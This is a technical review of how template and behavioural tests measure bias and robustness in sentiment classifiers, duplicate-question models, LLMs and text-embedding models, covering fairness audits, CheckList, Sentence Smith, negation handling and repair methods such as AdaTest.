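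The fairness test compares groups using the template "I am a {group} {noun}", as in "I am a black woman", and the correct label is neutral. The three commercial services always labeled these sentences neutral. The BERT classifier trained on film reviews always labeled them negative when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive for groups such as Asian and straight. BERT had no neutral label, so it could hardly have passed, but that doesn't explain why it labeled some groups negative and others positive. The sentence expresses no opinion, so the label must come mostly from the group word.

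Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing shows only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". A service will pass if it labels every plain statement of fact "neutral", as these mostly did. The test doesn't show whether the same group word would change the score of a borderline complaint. It also doesn't cover groups missing from the list, or text written by members of a group, whose dialect a classifier could misread even if it treats every group word alike.

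Later tests covered more groups. *Automated Ableism* (2023) found that adding words for disabled people to a sentence lowered its score by 0.25 in VADER and 0.21 in TextBlob, two widely used sentiment tools. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the sentences and tested 14 popular downloadable sentiment models. It counted a failure when swapping the group changed the score by more than 0.2. On average, the models failed 5.8% of the gender cases, 11.2% of the race cases, 17% of the religion cases and 20.5% of the disability cases.

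The swaps themselves may have caused some of those failures. When the language model changed a young athlete from Christian to Jewish to Muslim, it also changed the event from basketball to the Maccabiah Games to a kabaddi tournament. A difference in sentiment scores between those sentences could come from the event. Kardkovács and colleagues discarded 2,248 faulty cases, some automatically and some by hand. A fixed template lowers this risk because a program changes only the group word.

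### The 2026 audit of language models

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, applied the same idea to general-purpose language models on a much larger scale. They swapped the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. The models did four tasks for each type of name. One was always to judge sentiment towards the named target, and the others included judging a politician's leadership, a country's credibility and a company's financial risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 templates for each task. Testing 16 openly available models in three languages with four prompts produced 1.9 billion results.

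Each label has a weight, for example 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative. The score s for a name in a sentence is the average weight according to the model's probabilities. The researchers then compare it with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence:

δ = (s − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. If a model gives "positive" 10%, "neutral" 30% and "negative" 60%, then s = 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.5. With a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, δ is −1. Averaging δ over the templates gives the name's bias score.

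Sweden had the highest score of any country, at +0.62, and North Korea the lowest, at −1.26. Western countries averaged +0.277 and Global South countries −0.053. Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, compared with −0.052 for the right and far right, and women scored higher than men. Israel scored above average on three of the four tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law. Country scores varied least on the sentiment task, where most were close to neutral.

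Scores were larger in English than in Russian or Chinese, but the overall pattern was the same. Russia and China scored lower in their own languages than in English. Larger models had larger scores, and models trained to follow instructions had smaller scores than the versions without that training.

These scores don't show how much a name changes a model's answers. Because the formula divides by σ, a country that always scores one standard deviation below average gets −1 whether σ is 0.1 or 0.001. The larger scores of larger models may only mean that they rank the names more consistently. The accuracy figures give a better idea of the practical effect. Most names had F1 scores close to the average, but North Korea's was 0.10 below that of the average country.

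The audit has several good controls. Elbouanani and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to write sentences that imply the right label without referring to facts about any real country, company or person. They ran their significance tests on one average per name rather than on every result, which avoids treating thousands of related cases as independent. They also repeated the measurement on sentences from news reports, tweets and fact-checks. In the models they checked, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.98, mostly above 0.8. But GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the real sentences to remove clues to the original name, so the comparison is not entirely between artificial and natural text.

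Some of the sentences don't have one clearly correct label. One describes blocked aid and mass displacement in areas governed by "X", and the model must choose from four levels of urgency. A reader might reasonably hesitate between "high" and "critical" and use knowledge of the country to decide. The researchers accept that some differences may reflect such knowledge rather than unfairness, and that rewording a template can change the scores.

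### Rewording the template

That last problem is the main objection to all these tests. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the seven emotion templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus in 40 ways. For example, "The situation makes {person} feel {emotion}" became "{person} is feeling {emotion} due to the situation". Other experts reviewed the new versions. The researchers then tested a RoBERTa sentiment model for a gender gap on each template separately.

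Thirteen of the 40 rewordings led to a different conclusion from the original. In nine, a significant gap in favour of men disappeared. In three, such a gap appeared where the original had none, and in one, the gap reversed. Rewording had a greater effect in other tasks. One test measured how a masked language model associates personality traits with gender. With the original template, "{person} is {trait}", the model linked about 22% of positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

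For sentiment, the evidence is less damaging than "13 of 40" suggests. A gap that is only just statistically significant can lose its significance after a tiny change. Some rewordings also changed more than the style. One turned "{person} feels {emotion}" into a sentence about a person dealing with a situation, which needs a different list of emotion words. Across all 40 rewordings, 28 favoured men, one favoured women and 11 had no significant gap. Someone who tested only one template could have found any of these three results, but all 40 together indicate that this model usually scores sentences about men higher.

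### More templates, reported spread and natural sentences

Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of templates. Adding more words to the slots is not a substitute. The 460,000 prompts in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), for example, come from only 26 templates.

A test can use more templates without running more cases. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 200 stereotypes using hundreds of templates. It then estimated each model's result for the full set of answers from just 200 of them. The estimates were off by an average of 10.63 percentage points when all 200 answers came from one template, but by 1.86 points when they came from a random sample across the templates. The templates varied the task and the role given to the model as well as the wording, so wording alone accounts for only part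 of the difference.

A report should also give the spread across templates, as in the count of 28, one and 11 above, and not only an average. Some of that spread is random variation in a model's answers. Gan and colleagues found that answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings, and in 6.3% of cases when they asked the identical question three times. The report should count refusals separately. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested how language models rate different places on traits such as intelligence. Rewording the prompt left the pattern of bias largely unchanged, but in one setting, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals from 10% to 61%.

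Another remedy is to swap names in sentences that people actually wrote. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial celebrities. The gap between the highest and lowest sentiment scores for the same comment averaged 0.36 to 0.42, on a scale two points wide. That gap depends on the two most extreme names, and the standard deviation across names averaged only 0.07 to 0.08.

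Natural sentences need screening, because a new name can make a true sentence false. For this reason, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) excluded sentences with phrases such as "US President Donald Trump". The study put 1,319 politicians' names into each of 450 news sentences and tested seven models in six languages. In all 42 combinations of model and language, some labels changed with the name. Using invented names reduced this inconsistency but did not remove it, so part of it probably has nothing to do with the politicians' reputations.

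Gaps may also be smaller in natural sentences. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) tested links between gender and occupation in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found more bias with five-word templates than with natural sentences averaging 16 words. A short template gives the model little other context. In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, average gender differences were also somewhat larger on the neutral templates than on the full set for most of the scores. A gap measured on "I saw {person} in the market" may therefore overstate the gap on a detailed customer complaint. To measure the gap on complaints, a company has to swap names in its own customers' messages.

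## What template tests found in similarity models

Changing a name in a sentence should not change its sentiment label, but changing a name in only one of two duplicate questions usually means they are no longer duplicates. A similarity label describes a pair of texts, so the tester has to control how the two texts differ as well as what each contains.

### Building a test from two texts

A paired template has to specify which slots take the same word in both texts. One test by Ribeiro and colleagues asks about a person's life before and after a change of career. Its template could look like this:

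- `What was {name}'s life before becoming {a:job}?`
- `What was {name}'s life after becoming {a:job}?`

The correct label for each pair is "different". With 20 names and 10 jobs, the template gives 200 pairs if both questions use the same name and job. Filling the two questions independently would give 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs, all still correctly labelled "different". But in 39,800 of them the name or job would differ too, so a model could label those pairs correctly without distinguishing "before" from "after".

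Other templates need two different names. If one name filled both slots of "Is {name1} hurting {name2}?", swapping the names would produce the same question, and the label "different" would be wrong.

A classifier trained on Quora questions returns a yes/no answer, which the tester can compare directly with the label. If a model returns a graded score, the tester must first choose a cut-off, such as the 2.5 out of 5 that Xing and colleagues use for STS-B. Choosing a cut-off is harder for text-embedding models, which are now often used to measure similarity in practice. These models turn each text into a vector, and two texts are compared by the cosine similarity of their vectors. A search engine can compute its documents' vectors in advance, so comparing a new query with all of them takes little computation.

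Cosine similarity has no natural boundary between "same" and "different", and the range of scores varies between models. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, looked at STS-B pairs that people had scored in the lowest fifth of the scale. Most embedding models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 models gave them 0.6 to 1. A cut-off that works for one model can therefore be useless for another. A tester can use labelled pairs to set a cut-off for each model, or avoid cut-offs by comparing the cosines of two pairs.

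Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, take the second approach. They start from a sentence s, a paraphrase p, and a near-copy f whose meaning has changed. The model fails if

sim(s, f) ≥ sim(s, p).

In one example, Cao applies the rule to the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated the two as 0.96 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-copy negates the original. The model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negated version 0.94. Of the nine models in the example, eight scored the negated version higher and one gave both 0.95, so all nine fail.

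The rule checks only the order of the two scores. A model that gives the paraphrase 0.951 and the negated version 0.950 passes, but a product that counts any score above 0.9 as a match would still match the negated version.

### CheckList's results on duplicate questions

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier that labelled 91.1% and 91.3% of Quora pairs correctly. The table gives their failure rates in percent for the tests with fixed labels. The last two columns convert these rates into the share of pairs each model called duplicates, which makes tests with opposite correct answers easier to compare.

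| Pair | Right answer | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures | BERT "duplicate" | RoBERTa "duplicate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photographer / an accredited photographer | Different | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| more vocal / more outspoken | Same | 22.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 60.8 |
| more optimistic / less pessimistic | Same | 69.4 | 100.0 | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| a positive person / a person who is not negative | Same | 81.6 | 88.6 | 18.4 | 11.4 |
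| a person who is not biased / a biased person | Different | 18.6 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| is an advisor / used to be an advisor | Different | 61.8 | 96.8 | 61.8 | 96.8 |
| eat after 10pm / eat before 10pm | Different | 98.0 | 34.4 | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| life before becoming an agent / life after | Different | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| he would reject her / she would reject him | Different | 79.0 | 96.6 | 79.0 | 96.6 |
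| Lindsey's family / his (Jack's) family | Different | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Are tigers heavier than insects? / What is heavier, insects or tigers? | Same | 99.6 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / names reversed | Same | 81.8 | 100.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / names reversed | Different | 28.6 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 0.0 |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Same | 65.8 | 98.6 | 34.2 | 1.4 |
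| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Different | 97.4 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 100.0 |

The published rates for the "hurting" pairs are 71.4% and 100%. The table is based on the assumption that these rates reflect the error Luz de Araujo and Roth found in the released answer key. For the "not negative" test, Ribeiro and colleagues write that the questions "should be duplicate" but print the sign for "different" beside the example. The table follows the written description.

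Ribeiro and colleagues printed only a selection of their tests, so an average of these rates would mean little, and comparing rows is more useful. The two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on Quora questions, yet BERT called every "before becoming" pair a duplicate and RoBERTa called none of them duplicates. RoBERTa was less reliable on questions about eating before and after 10pm, failing about a third of them.

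Small changes to real Quora questions caused fewer errors. A typo in one question changed BERT's answer in 18.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 12.0%. Replacing words with synonyms changed about 13% of both models' answers, and putting the same new name in both questions changed 11.8% of BERT's answers and 9.4% of RoBERTa's.

Swapping the order of the two questions changed 4.4% of BERT's answers and 2.2% of RoBERTa's, even though order doesn't affect whether two questions are duplicates. These classifiers process both questions as one input, so one has to come first. An embedding model that processes each text separately and in the same way can't make this error, because the cosine of two vectors is the same in either order. In the cases that check whether several answers are logically consistent, BERT's answers were inconsistent 9.7% of the time and RoBERTa's 8.5%.

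### Does word overlap explain the errors?

The simplest explanation for the failures is that the models classify a pair as duplicates if it shares enough words. *PAWS* (2019) provides some evidence for this, using pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. In one pair, the first sentence is about an office worker with a drinking problem who hit the bottle, and the second is about a manager who hit a worker with a bottle. A BERT model trained on Quora questions classified all but one of the examples printed in the paper as paraphrases, as did a model that ignores word order.

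*Out of Order* (2020) gives a similar example for a RoBERTa classifier with 91.12% accuracy on Quora question pairs. The classifier correctly labeled "Does marijuana cause cancer?" a duplicate of a question about smoking marijuana and lung cancer. Shuffling the second question's words into nonsense did not change the label, and it raised the classifier's confidence from 0.96 to as much as 0.99. The classifier also labeled "Does cancer cause marijuana?" a duplicate of the original question, with a confidence of 0.77.

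But word overlap can't explain much of the CheckList table. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and its reversed version contain exactly the same words, so a model that counted shared words would label them duplicates every time, but RoBERTa never did. It also labeled every "before becoming" pair "different", although only one word changes. In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues paired questions with close paraphrases, such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" and "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?" BERT wrongly labeled 69.0% of these pairs "different", and RoBERTa 25.0%.

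The results fit a mixture of cues better, and one of those cues seems to be the word "not". BERT answered "different" for about 81% of the pairs in which only one question contained "not", whether the adjective stayed the same ("biased") or changed to its opposite ("positive" and "negative"). If the adjectives had no effect, a model's failure rates on these two tests would add up to 100%. BERT's add up to 100.2%, so there is no sign that the adjectives affected its answers. RoBERTa's add up to 88.6%, so the adjectives had at most a small effect.

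The matched tests suggested that RoBERTa also relies on the order of the names. It usually answered "different" if the names changed places and "duplicate" if they didn't, even when "he" and "she" had switched roles. In the "before becoming" pairs, however, the name stays in place and RoBERTa still answered "different". The question about cancer causing marijuana is another exception, because RoBERTa answered "duplicate" even though the two nouns were reversed. That is a single question on a separately trained RoBERTa, so it can't show whether names and ordinary nouns have different effects. A tester could find out with a template such as "Does {noun1} cause {noun2}?" and its reverse.

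Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from their name tests that the models rely too heavily on names. When they kept the first word and the names in a question and used RoBERTa to rewrite the rest, BERT still classified the pair as duplicates in 30.0% of cases and the RoBERTa classifier in 32.8%, which supports their conclusion. However, when they changed the name in only one question, for instance from Donald Trump to John Green, the models still classified the pair as duplicates in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases, respectively. A model that relied heavily on names should have classified fewer of these pairs as duplicates. Together, the tests suggest that names have too much influence in some questions and too little in others.

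### NLPLego's quarter of a million tests

NLPLego, which rebuilds sentences by adding phrases back, produces a much larger set of pairs with high overlap. Ji and colleagues ran it on the 40,430 pairs in the Quora development set and got 262,462 tests. Each test pairs a shorter question with a more detailed version, and the expected answer is always "different". For example, one test pairs "How can I delete my Instagram account?" with the same question followed by "if I don't know my own password or email".

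| | ERNIE 2.0 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Quora pairs | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| Reported failures | 144,736 | 137,855 |
| Share of tests failed | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| Precision | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Estimated real errors | 135,328 | 126,551 |

Precision is the share of reported failures that human judges accepted as errors. Ji and colleagues estimated it from samples and used it to scale down the number of reported failures. Their headline figure of 261,879 errors is the sum of the estimates for the two models, so it probably includes many question pairs twice. ERNIE 2.0 was almost four points more accurate than RoBERTa on ordinary Quora pairs but failed slightly more of the tests.

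For comparison, Ji and colleagues also ran the automatic changes built into CheckList on the same questions. ERNIE 2.0 failed 16.9% of the resulting 246,296 tests and RoBERTa failed 7.1%. The researchers say NLPLego had higher precision in every case, but their table lists 95.8% for CheckList and 91.8% for NLPLego when testing RoBERTa on question pairs.

Some false alarms came from additions that carry no information. One pair differed only in spelling out the abbreviation "CPL", and others differed only by the word "the". Ji and colleagues take the results as a sign that the models rely on how many words two questions share. Their tests can't confirm this, because every pair has high overlap and the same expected answer. The label "different" also suits some pairs better than others. A person who can't remember a password needs different instructions for deleting an account, but adding "to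 work and study" to "Which country is most suitable for an Indian electronic engineer?" might not change which page of answers is useful.

### Large language models on plain templates

Xing and colleagues gave similarity templates to four general-purpose models. The table shows failure rates before any of their expansion steps.

| Model | Templates written by people | Descriptions by people, templates by a model | Both written by a model |
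|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.48% | 26.72% | 27.66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.16% | 32.95% | 31.37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28.13% | 25.86% | 27.38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.94% | 32.95% | 19.91% |

GPT-4o did far better than the others on the human-written templates. On the templates written entirely by a language model, Llama 3 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, had the lowest failure rate. Llama 3 8B is unlikely to be better than GPT-4o at judging meaning, so that ranking probably reflects the labels or the prompt.

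Models were prompted to judge whether two sentences are "semantically similar", but the human-written templates come from tests of duplicate questions. "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" are similar in meaning by ordinary standards but aren't duplicates, so a model that answers "similar" follows the instruction and still fails the test. Xing and colleagues used equal numbers of templates for each label, so a model that always answered "similar" would fail about half the cases, close to Llama 3 8B's failure rate of 50.94%. Separate failure rates for the two labels would show whether Llama 3 8B did this.

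The small models had learned Quora's definition of a duplicate question from examples. On the same human-written templates, an XLNet classifier trained on Quora questions failed 4.14% of cases, fewer than GPT-4o, but its votes had helped filter those cases. A fairer comparison would use unfiltered cases and define a duplicate in GPT-4o's prompt, for instance as two questions for which one answer would fully satisfy both people asking.

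### Near-copies with altered meaning

Li and colleagues built Sentence Smith to test embedding models with sentences that look almost the same but mean something else. It edits a representation of the meaning and then writes a new sentence from it:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph in Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation for who does what to whom. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph has a node for biting, linked to the snake as the biter and the tiger as the bitten.
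2. A program makes one change to the graph, such as exchanging the snake and the tiger.
3. A language model turns the graph back into a sentence, here "The tiger bites the snake".
4. Another model checks whether the new sentence contradicts the original. Li and colleagues kept only the sentences for which this model was more than 90% confident of a contradiction.

"A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" paraphrases the original sentence. It shares fewer words with the original than the edited sentence does, but the embedding model should still place it closer to the original.

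Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models on 13,193 such triplets. The table shows how often the edited sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was.

| Edit | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite ("big" → "small") | 30.96% |
| Add a negation ("approve" → "disapprove") | 29.17% |
| Exchange two parts of the graph | 20.84% |
| Remove a detail | 10.33% |
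| Replace a word with a broader term ("snake" → "animal") | 8.69% |

The edited sentences are reliable test cases. Two people checked 200 of them and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of each sample. They rated 34% to 45% as less fluent than the original, so clumsy wording may have made some edited sentences less similar to the original and the test easier.

The low failure rate for broader terms, 8.69%, is harder to interpret. It may result from Li and colleagues' filter. "The snake bites the tiger" implies "The animal bites the tiger", so a check for contradictions would remove the edited sentence. The cases that remain are more like "Penguins can't fly" changed to "Birds can't fly", so the rate is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary broader terms. Li and colleagues suggest that models handle this edit better because the change in meaning is subtler, but a subtler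 change should bring the edited sentence closer to the original and cause more failures.

Word overlap matters more here than it did for the duplicate-question classifiers. Li and colleagues used paraphrases from the PAWS collection, which have an average word similarity of 0.9 to the original, and paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which average 0.4. The model LaBSE scored 0.97 on the PAWS set and 0.54 on the ChatGPT set. The best model overall, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80. These scores combine the two-pair comparison with a measure of how well similarity separates paraphrases from edited sentences across the whole set. When a paraphrase uses new words, many models score it as less similar to the original than an edited sentence that keeps the old words.

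General benchmarks only partly predict these results. The models' ranking on these tests correlated at 0.54 with their ranking on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a large collection of tasks such as search and classification. The model cde-small-v1 was the best small model on that benchmark in October 2024 but came 19th of 29 on the edited sentences.

### Negation in embedding models

Cao tested negation separately, using eight recent embedding models and two older ones. A program negated the first sentence in each STS-B pair, for example changing "The horse is white" to "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negated copy or to the other sentence in the pair.

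For pairs that people scored in the top fifth of the scale, the recent models placed the true paraphrase closer to the original than the negated copy in 77.25% of cases. For pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated copy was closer in 51.57% of cases. The models therefore place a negated copy about as close to the original as a sentence that is roughly equivalent to it. For pairs in the bottom fifth, the negated copy was closer in 99.27% of cases, but this is hardly an error, because the other sentence is usually about something else.

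*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) measured the angle between the vectors of two sentences, where a smaller angle means greater similarity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the sentences based on 1,200 words from WordNet. The table gives average angles in degrees for three of the seven models tested.

| Change to the sentence | SBERT | SimCSE | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
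| Synonym | 18.13 | 9.39 | 12.40 |
| Antonym | 27.21 | 21.00 | 17.04 |
| Negation | 38.48 | 26.75 | 21.84 |
| Active to passive | 25.12 | 15.51 | 27.09 |
| Paraphrase | 42.59 | 26.16 | 27.17 |

On average, all seven models moved a sentence's vector further for an antonym swap than for a synonym swap, so they do distinguish the two. But six of them placed paraphrases further from the original sentence than negated copies, while SimCSE placed the negated copies further away by about half a degree. Each kind of change was tested on different sentences, so these averages don't show how often a model would rank a particular paraphrase below a particular negation. Llama 3 is also a text-generating model that was not trained to produce sentence vectors for comparison.

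Cao's proposed repair leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation. Here is an invented example with three dimensions, the last of which registers negation:

- Original: (3, 1, 1)
- Paraphrase: (2, 2, 1)
- Negated copy: (3, 1, 0)

The original has a cosine of 0.90 with the paraphrase and 0.95 with the negated copy, so the model fails. Doubling the last dimension in all three vectors changes the cosines to 0.93 and 0.85, and the model passes.

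Real vectors have about a thousand dimensions or more, and nobody knows in advance which ones matter. Cao's method takes a few hundred or more triplets of an original, a paraphrase and a negated copy. For each dimension k it calculates v̄ₖ, the average amount that the dimension adds to the gap between the paraphrase's cosine and the negated copy's, and rescales these amounts so that the largest is 1. The weight is then

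wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·v̄ⱼ),

where a controls how strongly the method favours the useful dimensions. With a = 0, all dimensions have equal weight and the cosines stay as they were.

On STS-B, the weights raised the recent models' average accuracy from 77.25% to 81.93%, while the correlation between their scores and human similarity scores fell only from 86.63 to 85.66. The best model, mxbai-embed-large-v1, rose from 83.64% to 89.27%, so it still scored the negated copy higher in more than a tenth of cases.

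Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark where a model must pick the right paraphrase from three sentences that combine negations and antonyms. For "The soup is hot", the right choice might be "The soup is not cold". The older models averaged 33.32%, about the same as guessing (33.33%), and the recent ones averaged 58.64%. Learned weights helped much more when the training examples resembled the test. Weights learned from STS-B added only 2.38 points to the recent models' average, while weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples added 14.52 points, raising it to 73.74%. Using 1,000 examples added little more.

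A larger model helped in one case. The seven-billion-parameter gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 81.78% without new weights and 87.43% with them. But SFR-Embedding-2_R, about the same size, scored only 58.52% without new weights, no better than the average of the much smaller models.

### Is a sentence similar to its negation?

These failure rates are based on the assumption that a negated sentence should be far from the original. Cao points out that whether it should be depends on what similarity means. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse, but they can't both be true. In Cao's view, the STS-B scale mainly measures shared topic, which partly explains why a model trained to match it might place the two sentences close together.

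The STS-B annotators' guide gives only 2 out of 5 to two sentences about flying out of a nest and into it, though they share a topic and nearly all their details. By that standard, a contradiction belongs at about 0.4 on Cao's scale from 0 to 1. The embedding models treated negated copies like pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which is too high even for STS-B. The guide's example is a single pair that differs in direction rather than negation, so it doesn't settle where every negated sentence belongs.

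Li and colleagues draw on an older distinction between similarity and relatedness. "Hot" and "cold" are closely related because both describe temperature, but they aren't similar in meaning. Datasets differ in whether people were asked to rate similarity or relatedness, and it is often unclear what the raters had in mind. A model can therefore do well on one dataset and badly on another without being inconsistent.

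For duplicate questions, the right label also depends on the kind of question. "How can I become a biased person?" and "How can I become a person who is not biased?" call for opposite advice, so they are not duplicates. But anyone who can answer "Is the horse white?" can also answer "Is the horse not white?", so a website could reasonably treat those as duplicates. A template that adds "not" to one question therefore needs separate labels for how-to questions and yes/no questions.

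How much these failures matter depends on what the embedding model is used for. Cao notes that some developers use embedding similarity to check a chatbot's answer against a reference answer. If a negated answer scores high in that check, the system accepts a wrong answer as right, so the 29.17% failure rate on negation that Sentence Smith reports is a serious fault. For sorting messages by topic, it doesn't matter whether the paraphrase or the negated copy scores higher, as long as both score above messages on other topics.

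A search engine may even need to return both. Someone who searches for "this drug prevents migraines" would probably want to see a study that found it doesn't. A suitable test for a search engine would compare each of the two sentences with a text on another topic, and Cao's figure of 99.27% suggests that current models would nearly always pass the negation half.

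## Repairing a failure and testing the repair

Developers usually repair a failure by training the model further on cases it got wrong. If a classifier labels "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" as negative, a developer fills that sentence's template a few hundred times, labels the results correctly and fine-tunes the classifier on them. The failure rate on similar cases usually drops sharply, as Yang and colleagues found.

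But the model may have learned only the template. If every training sentence that starts with "I thought" and ends with "but it wasn't" has the label "positive", the model only needs to recognise those words. It would then label "I thought the plane would be great, but it wasn't" as positive, and testing more sentences about awful planes wouldn't reveal the mistake. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) found that language models do link grammatical patterns to the subject areas where those patterns occur in training data, and that the link sometimes overrides the meaning of a prompt.

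### How far training on a suite carries over

Luz de Araujo and Roth took BERT models trained on film reviews or pairs of Quora questions, trained them further on part of CheckList's suite, and tested them on the rest. In separate runs, they left each test, each capability (such as negation) and each test type (such as invariance) out of the further training once.

Their score G combines the average pass rate on the suite, s, with accuracy on ordinary data, a:

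G = 2sa / (s + a)

G is low if either s or a is low, so a model that passes the tests but no longer labels reviews accurately can't score well. Solving for s gives s = Ga / (2a − G). The failure rates in the table were calculated from the published scores with this formula, assuming that ordinary accuracy was the same whichever cases were missing from the training data.

| | Sentiment: suite only | Sentiment: suite and reviews | Questions: suite only | Questions: suite and Quora pairs |
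|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before the repair | 39.5% | 39.5% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Failures on new cases from the same tests | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Failures on left-out tests | 8.7% | 10.7% | 27.5% | 30.4% |
| Failures on left-out capabilities | 20.4% | 28.0% | 34.3% | 35.3% |
| Failures on left-out test types | 45.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% | 36.2% |
| Ordinary accuracy before the repair | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
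| Ordinary accuracy after the repair | 82.3% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 91.8% |

On new cases from the same tests, both models appeared almost completely repaired. But on capabilities left out of training, the question-pair model's failure rate barely changed. The sentiment model improved more, though part of that gain may have little to do with language skills. The sentiment classifier has no neutral label, so Luz de Araujo and Roth trained it to give "positive" and "negative" equal probability on neutral sentences. It could learn this from one capability and apply it to another.

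Training on the suite alone lowered the sentiment model's ordinary accuracy by more than nine percentage points. Adding film reviews to the training data reduced the drop to 0.9 points, or four sentences in a test set of 436.

Matched tests with opposite answers caused a problem when only one of them was in the training data. If the data include "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and its reverse, but no pairs about lying, a model can learn to answer "duplicate" whenever two names change places. It will then fail every "lying to" pair, because swapping the names changes the question. Leaving both tests out of training can give a better result than leaving out one, because the model never learns the shortcut.

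The researchers also tried seven techniques for improving generalisation, and none was consistently the best. Tripling dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut failures on left-out sentiment capabilities from 28.0% to 18.5% in the mixed setting, but raised failures on left-out question-pair capabilities from 35.3% to 37.1%. Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods available in 2023.

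An earlier experiment shows why new slot words are a weak test of a repair. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on a hate-speech test suite whose templates name seven target groups. The repair generalized best to groups left out of training, less well to left-out tests, and not at all to left-out capabilities. The model also performed worse on ordinary tweets after the training.

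### AdaTest: looking for what the repair broke

AdaTest treats the first repair as a draft. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe two loops, one for finding failures and one for repairing them:

1. The tester opens a topic, such as neutral statements about immigration, with a few example tests.
2. AdaTest gives GPT-3 about seven tests from the topic, favouring those the model fails or nearly fails, and GPT-3 writes many more.
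3. AdaTest runs the new tests on the model and puts the likeliest failures at the top.
4. The tester reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and rejects those with a wrong expected answer. The accepted tests go into GPT-3's next prompt.
5. After several rounds, the developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted tests.
6. The tester returns to step 2 with the repaired model.

Steps 2 to 4 move the suggestions towards failures. In one session, a commercial classifier gave "This is not good" a score of 0 for positive sentiment. A few suggestions later, it gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a score of 0.94.

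Step 6 matters because first repairs often overcorrect. After training on neutral sentences such as "I am an undocumented new hire", a RoBERTa model also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. A question model that had learned to match "more patient" with "less irritable" began to label "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. The next round of tests revealed these errors, and the developer added the misclassified examples to the training data with the right labels.

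Ribeiro and Lundberg tested the method on two large RoBERTa models, one that detects duplicate questions and one that classifies sentiment with three labels. They counted a CheckList topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its cases wrong. Before any repair, the question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39. For six failed topics per task, they compared training on 50 CheckList cases per topic with training on AdaTest's cases. AdaTest started from five examples. It ran for about three rounds on questions, producing an average of 42 tests per topic, and about four rounds on sentiment, producing an average of 56. For both methods, they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data.

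| Accuracy after training on six topics | Before | CheckList cases | AdaTest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| PAWS: similar wording, often different meaning | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Ordinary sentiment data | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| DynaSent: harder sentiment data | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

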